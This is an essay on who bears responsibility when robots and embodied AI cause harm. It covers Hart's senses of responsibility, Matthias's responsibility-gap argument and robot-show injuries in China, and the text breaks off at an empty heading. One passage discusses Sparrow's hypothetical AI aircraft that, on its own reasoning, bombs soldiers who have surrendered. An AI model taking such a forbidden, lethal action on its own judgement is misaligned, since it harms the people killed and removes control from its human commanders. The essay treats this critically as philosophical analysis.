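# Who is responsible when a robot acts: people, embodied AI and the division of responsibility

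## Embodied agents, the people around them, and what "responsible" means

Responsibility for robots that move among people is a topic in moral philosophy, law and safety engineering. It covers who must keep the robots from doing harm, who must explain an accident, who deserves blame for it and who has to pay. People have long asked the same questions about cars, lifts and factory presses, where somebody either worked the controls or set every motion in advance. Much of what driverless cars, delivery robots and humanoids do comes instead from software that learned from data, and no person directs each movement.

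### What an embodied agent is

An embodied agent is a machine with sensors and moving parts that chooses its own movements. "Chooses" means only that a computation picks the next movement. A welding arm that repeats one fixed path does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe these systems as an overlap between two older families: classical robots, which have bodies but often little ability to act on their own, and software agents, which can plan and act but have no body. They also concede that the phrase "embodied AI" is partly marketing for the latest stage of robotics.

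A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A humanoid robot that is told to perform a dance and works out its own balance and joint movements has some autonomy. A driverless car that also picks its lane and speed has more. Philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean the ability to weigh considerations and decide based on them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes this ability from running without human intervention, which a robot vacuum cleaner can do all day without weighing anything. Only the ability to weigh and decide bears on whether an agent can be morally responsible.

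### Where the behaviour comes from

Most robots of this kind today run on a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Developers train the policy instead of programming the robot's movements by hand. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) give an unusually complete account of this training for whole-body moves such as dancing in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* They started with 12,175 recordings of human motion, fitted to the proportions of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, and used 11,151 of them for training. In simulation, 8,192 copies of the robot practised at once by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. One training run took about 25 hours on a single graphics card.

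At each step the policy receives two things: the state of the robot's own body (joint angles and speeds, tilt, its previous action) and the human motion it has to copy. Its output is a correction *a* for every joint. The target angle is then

q_target = q_ref + α·a

where q_ref is the joint angle in the recorded motion and α is a fixed scale. A simple controller turns the target into a turning force,

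τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇

which pushes the joint from its present angle q towards the target and damps its speed q̇. The score rewards close copying and subtracts points for such things as slipping feet and jerky commands.

Nothing in the inputs or the score concerns other people, so a policy built this way would throw the same kick whether or not a child stood within reach. The research aimed for accurate copying, so this is not a defect in it, but a separate sensing system, a person with a remote control, or a fence has to keep the robot from hitting people. The method can produce kicks, and *BeyondMimic* (2025) reports a side kick on a real G1, with the robot's own processor computing each step in under a millisecond.

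Other robots do take in their surroundings. Vision-language-action models, which Perlo and colleagues describe, receive camera images and written instructions and generate movements much as a chatbot generates words. They can respond to a person in view, but they can also misidentify what the camera shows and produce a plausible but unsafe plan as a result.

Training usually ends before the robot ships, and the policy then stays fixed until the company sends an update. Exceptions include Sony's 1999 robot dog AIBO, which adapted its walk to its owner's house. A company that ships a fixed policy can test exactly what its customers will receive, but an update can change a robot that its owner has got used to, without the owner doing anything. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* (Moon, Cunha and colleagues) therefore treats updates as a separate phase of a robot's life, with its own accountability.

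### The people involved

A remote assistant answers a robot's questions or suggests a path but does not steer it, while a teleoperator directly controls its movements from a distance. A supervisor, on site or remote, watches the robot and steps in when needed. A deployer is the person or company that puts a robot to work in a particular place. An integrator combines the robot, its software and its surroundings into a working installation.

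| Party | What they can typically control | What they can typically know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the score, tests, updates | How the policy fails in tests; little about the places where it will run |
| Manufacturer | Motor strength, sensors, stop functions, the manual | Hardware limits and complaints from all buyers |
| Integrator | How the parts fit together, speed limits, fixed guards | How the parts interact; often little about the inside of the policy |
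| Deployer | Place, hours, crowd, barriers, staffing | The site and its visitors; about the software, what the seller discloses |
| Supervisor | Whether to step in, if the stop works fast enough | What is happening nearby; seldom why |
| Remote assistant | Answers and suggested paths | What the cameras and messages show |
| Teleoperator | The movements themselves, while the connection holds | What the cameras show, with some delay |
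| User | Requests and settings | Their own purpose and the instructions that came with the robot |
| Bystander | Where they stand | Often nothing |

One firm may have several of these roles. A company that rents out dancing robots and sends staff to supervise them is both a deployer and the supervisor's employer. Even so, control and knowledge tend to belong to different people. The developers, who understand the policy best, are absent when it acts, and the supervisor who can see the child coming did not build the robot and may know little about it. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, a news report on injuries at robot shows, an industry veteran told Hu Shujuan (胡, 2026) that operators in China need no licence and that a quick learner can pick up the job in an hour or two.

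A job title is also a poor guide to what its holder could do at a given moment. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary case of a crewless cargo ship. An operator steering it from shore sees a collision coming, but the connection drops before the operator can act, and the ship's own avoidance system takes over. The ship's cameras are covered in salt because someone neglected them, so the system fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's job was to steer clear, but no command could have reached the ship after the connection failed, so Porter and colleagues do not hold the failure to steer against the operator. Control has to be checked separately for each act, though, and the operator could still be responsible for not raising an alarm with the other crew if that was possible.

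### What a body adds

A robot's mistake can injure someone before anyone can correct it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can often be corrected before it does harm. In November 2025 a kindergarten class went to see a robot show at the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. The mother of one five-year-old reviewed the museum's video and said her daughter was standing still when the robot, under a staff member's control, came closer, took two more steps, raised a leg and spun. *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), says the robot kicked out four of the girl's teeth and that she needed three stitches in her face and was left with a scar.

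The girl had no time to react and had not agreed to anything. A buyer accepts some risk along with the machine, and a factory worker at least gets training, but a passer-by often does not know there is a risk. A passer-by may also be unable to move away. 星岛头条's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026) describes a robot that moved towards the crowd while performing at a mall in Chengdu in February 2026. There was no barrier, and an elderly onlooker tried to back away, found people packed close behind, and collided with the machine.

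Humanoid robots are hard to stop safely. A factory arm is normally safe once its power is off, and the main safety standards for industrial robots assume as much. But a walking biped falls over without power, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out, so its emergency stop has to be a skilled behaviour. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a design in which pressing the button starts a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable stand. The controller can do this only from certain states. In a fast run or in mid-air, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). In simulation, the stopping system in that paper succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike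 those in its training, which leaves roughly one failure in 28.

Robots on sale are often further behind. Hu (2026), in *机器人出事故谁担责？*, quotes Zhu Haifeng, a manager at the testing company TÜV SÜD, who said in November 2026 that many humanoids have no emergency button, and that running up to press one would add to the danger. In March 2026, a dancing robot slapped a boy in a Chinese street. Staff grabbed it at once, but it kept dancing in their arms for more than ten seconds before they could shut it off, according to 自由時報's *又出包！中國機器人表演到一半 突甩男童一巴掌還繼續跳* (2026), which was based on a widely shared video. In mid-2026, the international standards body ISO had a safety standard for self-balancing robots at the committee-draft stage. The draft covers industrial sites but not malls or museums.

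### Hart's four senses

It is hard to say who is responsible for such events partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, in which the word's meaning changes almost from sentence to sentence. Karin Boxer analyses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors found him sane and so responsible for his actions. The courts then held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life.

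Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" loosely. If two friends go climbing and agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. By that standard, a shop assistant whom the manager asks to keep children away from a robot for the afternoon also has one.

Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not anyone is at fault. Both storms and robots can have it. Porter and colleagues suggest deciding what counts as a contribution with a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. An event can have many causes under this test, which does not rank them.

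Capacity responsibility means having the mental abilities a person needs for blame to be appropriate. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's version to Aristotle and finds that it consists of two abilities, understanding the considerations relevant to one's action and directing one's behaviour.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. Hart also recognised a moral counterpart, which is what people mean when they call the captain morally responsible for the deaths. A clearer name for this is culpability, which means deserving blame for a wrong.

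### Blame, answers and the two conditions

Culpability and liability do not always occur together. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless, and a person may deserve blame for something no law forbids. Hart's list does not single out a milder relation that Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, calls answerability. A person is answerable when someone may properly ask him to explain and respond, whatever the explanation turns out to be. Duff asks the reader to imagine coming home to a badly damaged car and a man who says he drove into it. It would be premature to blame him, because he may have swerved to avoid a child, or his steering may have failed although he had looked after it well. But he owes the owner an explanation, and if he shrugs and walks off he does a further wrong. If he does explain, the owner may still blame him if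 the explanation is inadequate.

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person had enough freedom or power over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they were aware, or in many accounts should have been aware, of what they were doing and what might follow. Duff illustrates both with a guest who breaks a Ming vase. The guest lacks control if a running child knocked them into it, and lacks knowledge if the owner had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened. In each case the guest is one cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it.

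Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of John, who presses what he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. If he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier choice. They disagree about how aware he must have been when he made it. Some hold that people are blameworthy only if they consciously believe at the time that they are doing wrong, which would excuse a great deal of ordinary carelessness. With robots, responsibility often depends entirely on the earlier choice, because by the time a machine moves, nobody may be able to intervene.

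These kinds of responsibility concern past events, but responsibility can also concern what somebody ought now to bring about or prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revise Hart's list to include both. They keep culpability, split the duty to explain into a moral form that any person may owe and a public form that officials owe to citizens, and add "active responsibility", the duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. Each of the four can have a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

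Porter and colleagues, a group of eight researchers in computer science, law and philosophy, designed a framework for accidents with AI that is a useful check on these lists. It also includes causal, role and legal liability responsibility, and adds moral responsibility as a fourth sense. They leave out capacity because they assume that the people concerned have it. In their framework, a robot can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, so it can be a cause of harm but can never bear liability or blame. Having been a cause is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but is not enough to establish either.

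Porter and colleagues' framework is narrower than Duff's account in one respect. They ask an actor for reasons only once control and knowledge are established, so the careful driver whose steering failed has no moral responsibility of any kind. Under Duff's account, he still owes the owner an explanation. Duff's account suits robots better because, after an accident, nobody yet knows who had control or who knew what, and the way to find out is to require answers from people who may turn out to be blameless.

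### One kick in Linyi

*机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, in the newspaper 法治日报 (Legal Daily), describes an accident in March 2026 at a shopping mall in Linyi, in China's Shandong province, where four rented humanoid robots were performing on a stage. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told the audience to keep back, but some curious children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot was performing a continuous martial-arts sequence, and its leg hit a boy who had crossed the cordon. Liu Xiaocheng, who works for the rental firm, said the robot could not break off the routine in time once it had been given the command. The firm went with the boy to the doctor and paid his medical and nutrition costs in full.

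The robot was causally responsible, and so was the boy, who would have been out of its reach if he had stayed behind the line. So was whoever gave the command to start, whoever designed a routine that could not stop midway, and whoever chose a cordon that a child could climb over. Calling them causally responsible does not mean that any of them is to blame.

The role responsibilities belong to fewer parties, and each duty is different. Zhang Li, a law professor who spoke to Legal Daily about such accidents in general, said that organisers and managers of public places must take safety measures such as fencing, that manufacturers must give adequate warning of a product's limits, and that a rental firm which sends its own operator is selling a service as well as lending a machine. Whoever brought the boy to the mall had a duty to mind him. The supervisor presumably had to keep people away and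 stop the robot if they came too close. By Porter and colleagues' criterion, a role is fair only if its holder can carry it out with the means available, so nobody can reasonably have a duty to halt a kick that cannot be halted. But a supervisor could have refused to start the sequence while children were pressing against the cordon, so a duty to refuse could be reasonable.

Capacity narrows down who could be responsible, but it doesn't identify any one of them as responsible. The adults had it, a young boy has it only in part, and the robot doesn't have it at all.

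The payment is little evidence that the firm that made it was legally liable. Liu explained that rental firms mostly accept the full cost voluntarily, to avoid disputes and keep their business relationships, and that his firm's contracts rarely specify who is responsible for an accident. If the family had sued, liability would have depended largely on the cause. Zhang reads the Chinese Civil Code as making an employer liable for an operator's mistake at work, an organiser for missing safety measures and a manufacturer for a defective product.

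All of these parties are answerable. The firm can fairly be asked why it ran kicks it could not interrupt, the mall why it settled for a cordon, and the manufacturer what it told the firm about stopping. Paying does not remove the duty to answer, as the Xiangyang case shows. 第一财经 reported that the company running the museum's show offered the girl's family 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, but called it humanitarian aid rather than compensation it was responsible for paying. The family wanted 150,000 yuan and did not accept. The amount may have mattered more to them than the label, but by calling the money aid, the company could offer it and leave open whether it had anything to answer for.

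Culpability is the hardest to place. If Liu's account is right, the person at the controls could not control the leg once the sequence had started, and so does not meet the control condition for that moment. Culpability seems easier to place in the decisions made before the show, when someone chose high kicks for a stage within reach of children and someone chose the cordon. The danger was not hard to foresee. The staff's own warnings are good evidence that they did foresee it, and the industry veteran who spoke to Hu had heard of robots bumping into children at other shows. Zhou Di, an engineer in the same report, recommends solid barriers for kicking routines and enforced limits on force and range of motion.

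We still don't know who was aware, before that morning, that the routine could not be interrupted. If the firm knew and went ahead behind a cordon, it took a risk with other people's children and deserves some of the blame. If the firm did not know, it could probably have found out by pressing stop during a rehearsal, so its ignorance is a poor excuse, like John's failure to read the booklet. If the manufacturer knew and kept quiet, a good part of the blame shifts to the manufacturer. In each case, somebody had both control and the means of knowing at some point before the kick, so Linyi is a poor example of a harm for which nobody is to blame.

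## The argument that learning robots leave nobody responsible

The robots in Linyi performed a routine that someone had chosen and could have rehearsed. A machine that keeps changing its behaviour after it is sold is a harder case, because nobody can test in advance behaviour it hasn't yet learned. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that such machines will do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Much of the later debate, about weapons as well as household robots, responds to this paper.

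### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

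Sometimes nobody is at fault for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Society therefore bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

Learning machines, he thinks, produce a growing class of harms that this scheme cannot handle. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

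1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control or knowledge of what it will do.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Most of the paper defends premise 2. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its maker can only test it. If it also keeps learning by trial and error in use, it has to make errors to learn, and the results of earlier tests no longer describe how it behaves. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer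 may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

His other example has become the standard one for robots. Sony sold AIBO, the robot dog mentioned earlier, as a toy and as a pet for small flats. It could learn words such as "come here" and, in experiments, new ways of walking when its built-in gait did badly on deep Persian carpets. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk and starts to gallop, because galloping reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. While galloping around the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, and why, or whether the parents are, because they put the dog into operation at home. He also asks whether nobody is responsible, because the dog's adaptation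 made the accident unforeseeable.

Matthias barely discusses premise 3. He attributes the errors to the machine but says the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. *Instrumental Robots* gives the usual reason for the premise, which is that only moral agents can be morally responsible and current AI is not a moral agent. Matthias also applies his conclusion to both moral responsibility and legal liability. But liability doesn't require culpability, so his argument shows at most that nobody is culpable.

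### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has made no targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial when an AI does it.

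The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

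Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with long-range artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he rejects it for one that really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

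The machine itself could be held responsible only if people could appropriately punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but neither would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

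Unlike Matthias, Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

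Sparrow's concession about artillery also applies to robots in homes and malls. The weapon he imagines acts on something like its own desires, beliefs and values, and he admits that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. A delivery robot or a dancing humanoid is autonomous only in that nobody directs each of its movements. Like an artillery shell, it may be hard to predict, but by Sparrow's own reasoning whoever sends it out remains responsible.

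He also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them, so that nobody is in control. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* responds that if an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, although the officer could not control what the child did. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the whole chain of command shares responsibility for what the weapon does.

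### Foreseeing the kind of harm

These replies challenge premise 1. People need some control to be responsible, but not necessarily over the particular movement that does the harm. The chapter's main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment and could not have known that a seizure was minutes away, but he knew he was at risk of one and chose to drive. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Sparrow's commander, who had control because he could have left the weapon switched off.

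Matthias anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, where he considers a manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He replies that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that it would not help anyone prevent a particular error. But the driver with epilepsy also knows only that a seizure is possible, and that is enough to blame him. A robot maker that has measured its product's failure rate knows more about the risk than the driver does about his.

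The same reasoning applies to the robot dog. An engineer could hardly have predicted that it would be galloping on a particular afternoon, but could much more easily have foreseen that a robot with no speed limit might hit somebody in a small flat, especially when the company sells it as a toy for children.

Foreseeing the kind of harm is not enough for blame, though. Everyone knows that ordinary cars can hit cyclists, and we don't blame a careful driver for every collision. So the chapter gives too little reason for treating the owner of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist as a candidate for punishment. Its reason is that the owner knew such cars could do this and used one anyway. The driver with epilepsy is to blame, if he is, because he exposed other people to more danger than he could reasonably ask them to accept. The same test applies to a robot's maker or deployer.

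### Releasing a machine that nobody can predict

Matthias says very little about negligence. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines for planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis.

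This defence doesn't work for a toy dog. Sony could have sold it with a fixed gait, or with a learned gait and a speed limit. In Matthias's story, somebody built a machine that could trade speed for battery life and added no safeguard for people nearby. People made that decision in advance and could have chosen differently. It looks careless, so the case that made the responsibility gap famous is probably one of negligence.

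Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager at a car company, or the head of a road safety agency, can be culpable for putting a driverless car on public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the developers, who have less power over that decision.

But releasing an unpredictable machine is not always negligent. A driverless car's behaviour may be impossible to predict in detail, yet it may still crash less often than the drivers it replaces. Simpson and Müller (2016, discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) compare such machines to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. They would accept some harm for which nobody is to blame if the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each individual as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

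Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide how safe is safe enough, even though the people at risk might reasonably disagree. They point to medical negligence, where courts have become less willing to let the profession itself decide what counts as proper care. The objection is a good one, but it concerns who sets the standard, and a company can meet even a fair standard and still hurt someone.

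### Policies fixed at release

Premise 2 depends heavily on the robot continuing to learn while in use, and most robots sold today do little of that. Matthias distinguishes a network that its maker trains and then leaves unchanged from one that goes on learning. The maker can at least test the first kind to find out how it behaves, but if a network keeps learning, what the maker learned from testing goes out of date.

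Matthias took reinforcement learning to mean that a robot learns while it is in use. Humanoids like those described earlier do this learning in simulation, where the mistakes he considered unavoidable injure nobody. Releasing an update is a new decision, made by people who could test the new version first.

Premise 2 is partly true. Nobody can work out everything a robot will do by reading its policy, even when the policy is fixed, and no test programme covers every living room and every child. This means the maker can't predict each failure, but it can still estimate how often failures will happen. A tyre company can't say which tyre will burst either, and we still expect it to know how often its tyres burst and to stop selling them if the rate is too high.

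Matthias's argument is stronger for robots that adapt in use. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that domestic and healthcare robots already adjust their behaviour continually to the people around them. But a maker usually decides what may change and by how much. If a care robot can learn when its owner likes to get up but cannot learn to move faster than walking pace, its maker can know roughly how hard it could hit someone without predicting its habits. Premise 2 holds fully only when a machine can change what makes it dangerous, without limits that its maker has tested. Selling such a machine for use around children would usually be negligent.

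### What remains without negligence

Two kinds of harm remain. The first is harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* generally rejects the responsibility gap but accepts that there may be one here. The second is foreseeable harm that happens although everyone took reasonable care. For example, a child could trip over the robot dog and break a wrist even though the robot has a soft shell, a low top speed and a good safety record.

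Neither is obviously a gap in any troubling sense. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that there are no such cases, because either a person is indirectly to blame, as a drunk is for what he does after losing control of himself, or the event was an accident and blame is not fitting.

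Matthias's own Mars example supports them. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible when the technician loses the vehicle in the sandstorm, and that the cost should be shared. If a blameless accident needs no culprit when the signal was slow, it is hard to see why it should need one when the machine has learned its behaviour. He would presumably answer that accidents of the second kind will become much more common. They may, but that is a reason to compensate victims properly and demand safer machines, and it doesn't show that anybody has escaped blame they deserved.

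Cases in which small faults lead to great harm are more difficult. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much strong intuitions call for. Suppose a robot cripples someone, and an investigation finds only a slightly vague manual, a slightly late inspection and a supervisor who looked away for two seconds. Each person at fault deserves a little blame, but the total may still seem much too small for the injury. Learning software can contribute to such cases, but they can also occur without it.

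### Four gaps

Organisations produced such cases long before robots did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that nobody in a bureaucracy or company may be culpable, simply because so many people each do a small part. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more participants and makes the process harder to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a driverless car, which involves a driver, a carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine learning company, other drivers whose data went into the system, a standards body, a traffic regulator and a licensing agency.

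They also argue that Matthias described only one of the four gaps mentioned earlier, the one in culpability. Applied to robots, the four look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | A driverless car causes an avoidable crash, and everyone who worked on it or approved it has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | A care worker cannot tell a resident's daughter why the lifting robot stopped halfway, because nobody explained the machine to her |
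| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A city rents patrol robots. A resident asks why one blocked her way, and the official refers her to a company that keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | Engineers reward a humanoid for accurate kicks and assume that someone else will keep children away |

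These gaps can occur separately. The city official may be unable to explain the patrol robot even though it hurt nobody. After a crash, an investigator may be able to explain every step and still find no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide failures of active responsibility between people who don't realise they have a duty and people who know it but still fail, because they lack training or are under pressure from superiors. The second group includes an operator who knows he should stop a robot show but whose boss wants it to continue. The active responsibility gap is probably the most useful of the four to work on, since closing it prevents some of the harms that raise the question of culpability.

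*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the claim that nobody is responsible when many people contribute to a harm. It discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted the captain's cabin with lights that could have warned him. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what.

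That seems right for the ferry, where some of the failures were serious, but it is less convincing where every failure was trivial. The distinction matters in practice for robots, because better records can show who was responsible only if someone deserves blame.

### Denying the gap, or denying that it matters

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the gap does not exist, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, some of which people can extend to machines, for instance by correcting a system after it has done harm. If he is right, premise 3 is false, at least in its absolute form, and premise 1 defines responsibility too narrowly.

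Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace disputes like this to an older one. Some philosophers think that people are responsible because they have certain abilities, such as control, and that these abilities determine whether our reactions to them are right or wrong. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that practices such as resentment and forgiveness are what make people responsible. Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments depend on the first view. Someone who holds the second can more easily say that the practices can change.

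Correcting the robot dog's gait may protect the next child, but it doesn't give the injured child's parents an explanation. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* emphasises demands for answers. The parents want to know why a toy was able to run that fast. The robot could supply a log of its joint angles, but only the people who built and sold it can give reasons for its speed.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can arise but denies that they are much of a problem. Champagne quotes his argument in order to attack it in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). Königs holds that a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligent, reckless or malicious behaviour led to the harm clearly remains blameworthy, however autonomous the machine. He therefore denies premise 2 for a large share of cases. He thinks gaps can arise only where nobody was careless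 or malicious, and that we needn't be too concerned about those cases.

Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, so a harmless gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He also denies that anyone can be negligent about what a truly autonomous robot does, since even a company run by saints would have no control over it. But he says that only strict autonomy, which resembles free will, produces gaps. No robot in this debate is known to have that, and the adaptive lift he borrows from Matthias surely doesn't. Königs is more convincing about existing machines. The main practical worry about gaps is that companies will stop trying to prevent harm, but they still have a reason to try if they can expect blame for carelessness.

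*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that people can sometimes achieve the purposes of blame in other ways. An engineer can prevent a repetition by fixing the system, and a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth without identifying a culprit. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of terrible choices. For example, if a rescue robot can reach only one of two trapped miners and makes the choice itself, no human has to live with having made it. Danaher doesn't dispute the three premises and denies only that the conclusion is always bad. His argument works best for choices with no right answer, so it doesn't fit a case like a kick at a shopping mall well.

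### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that today's machines are not moral agents, so they accept premise 3, but they deny that the conclusion follows. In their view, a person who lacked direct control may still be to blame for something they did earlier, and if nobody is to blame, there is no blame left unassigned. They think the debate has distracted people from the more serious problem of control gaps.

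A control gap is a difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The robot dog controls how fast it crosses the room, but the child's safety does not affect how it runs. That gap exists as soon as the dog starts to gallop, whether or not it hits anyone. The humanoid policy that would produce the same kick with a child in reach also has a control gap.

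Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. They list four ways to do this: making the artificial agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, engineering it to be safe, and controlling it socially. A speed limit would probably be enough for the dog. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ideas, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

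This improves on Matthias's question because it directs attention to the machine while there is still time to change it. But the question of blame remains, because a duty has to belong to somebody. If Sony could have closed the gap cheaply and didn't, the child's parents have good reason to blame Sony.

### The retribution gap

In 2016 Danaher described a problem that can remain even if the sceptics are right about blame. When somebody is seriously injured, people tend to want whoever caused it to be punished. If a robot caused the injury, punishing the robot is pointless, and there may be no human who deserves punishment. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. It can exist even when it is right that nobody is punished. For example, a grieving family may be told, correctly, that a death was an accident and still want someone punished.

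People looking for someone to blame may choose the wrong person. Stuart and Kneer cite Danaher's prediction that improper scapegoating, and even vigilantism, will increase as companies take advantage of responsibility gaps. An engineer whose decision two years earlier made an accident possible is far away and hard to identify, so people may instead blame the worker holding the remote control, who is standing next to the robot, often on video.

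## Ways people can answer for a robot without being at fault

When a robot injures someone, the worker holding the remote control may not be to blame, and sometimes nobody is. Somebody may still owe the injured person something. Several philosophers have tried to explain who and why, without claiming that whoever owes it did anything wrong.

The robot dog that gallops into a child is a good test of their answers if nobody was careless. Suppose it is the safer version, with a soft shell and a low top speed, and the parents followed the manual. The dog then learns a gait that keeps it under the speed limit but makes it take longer to stop, which nobody foresaw. It runs into the parents' small son and breaks his wrist.

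### Moral entanglement

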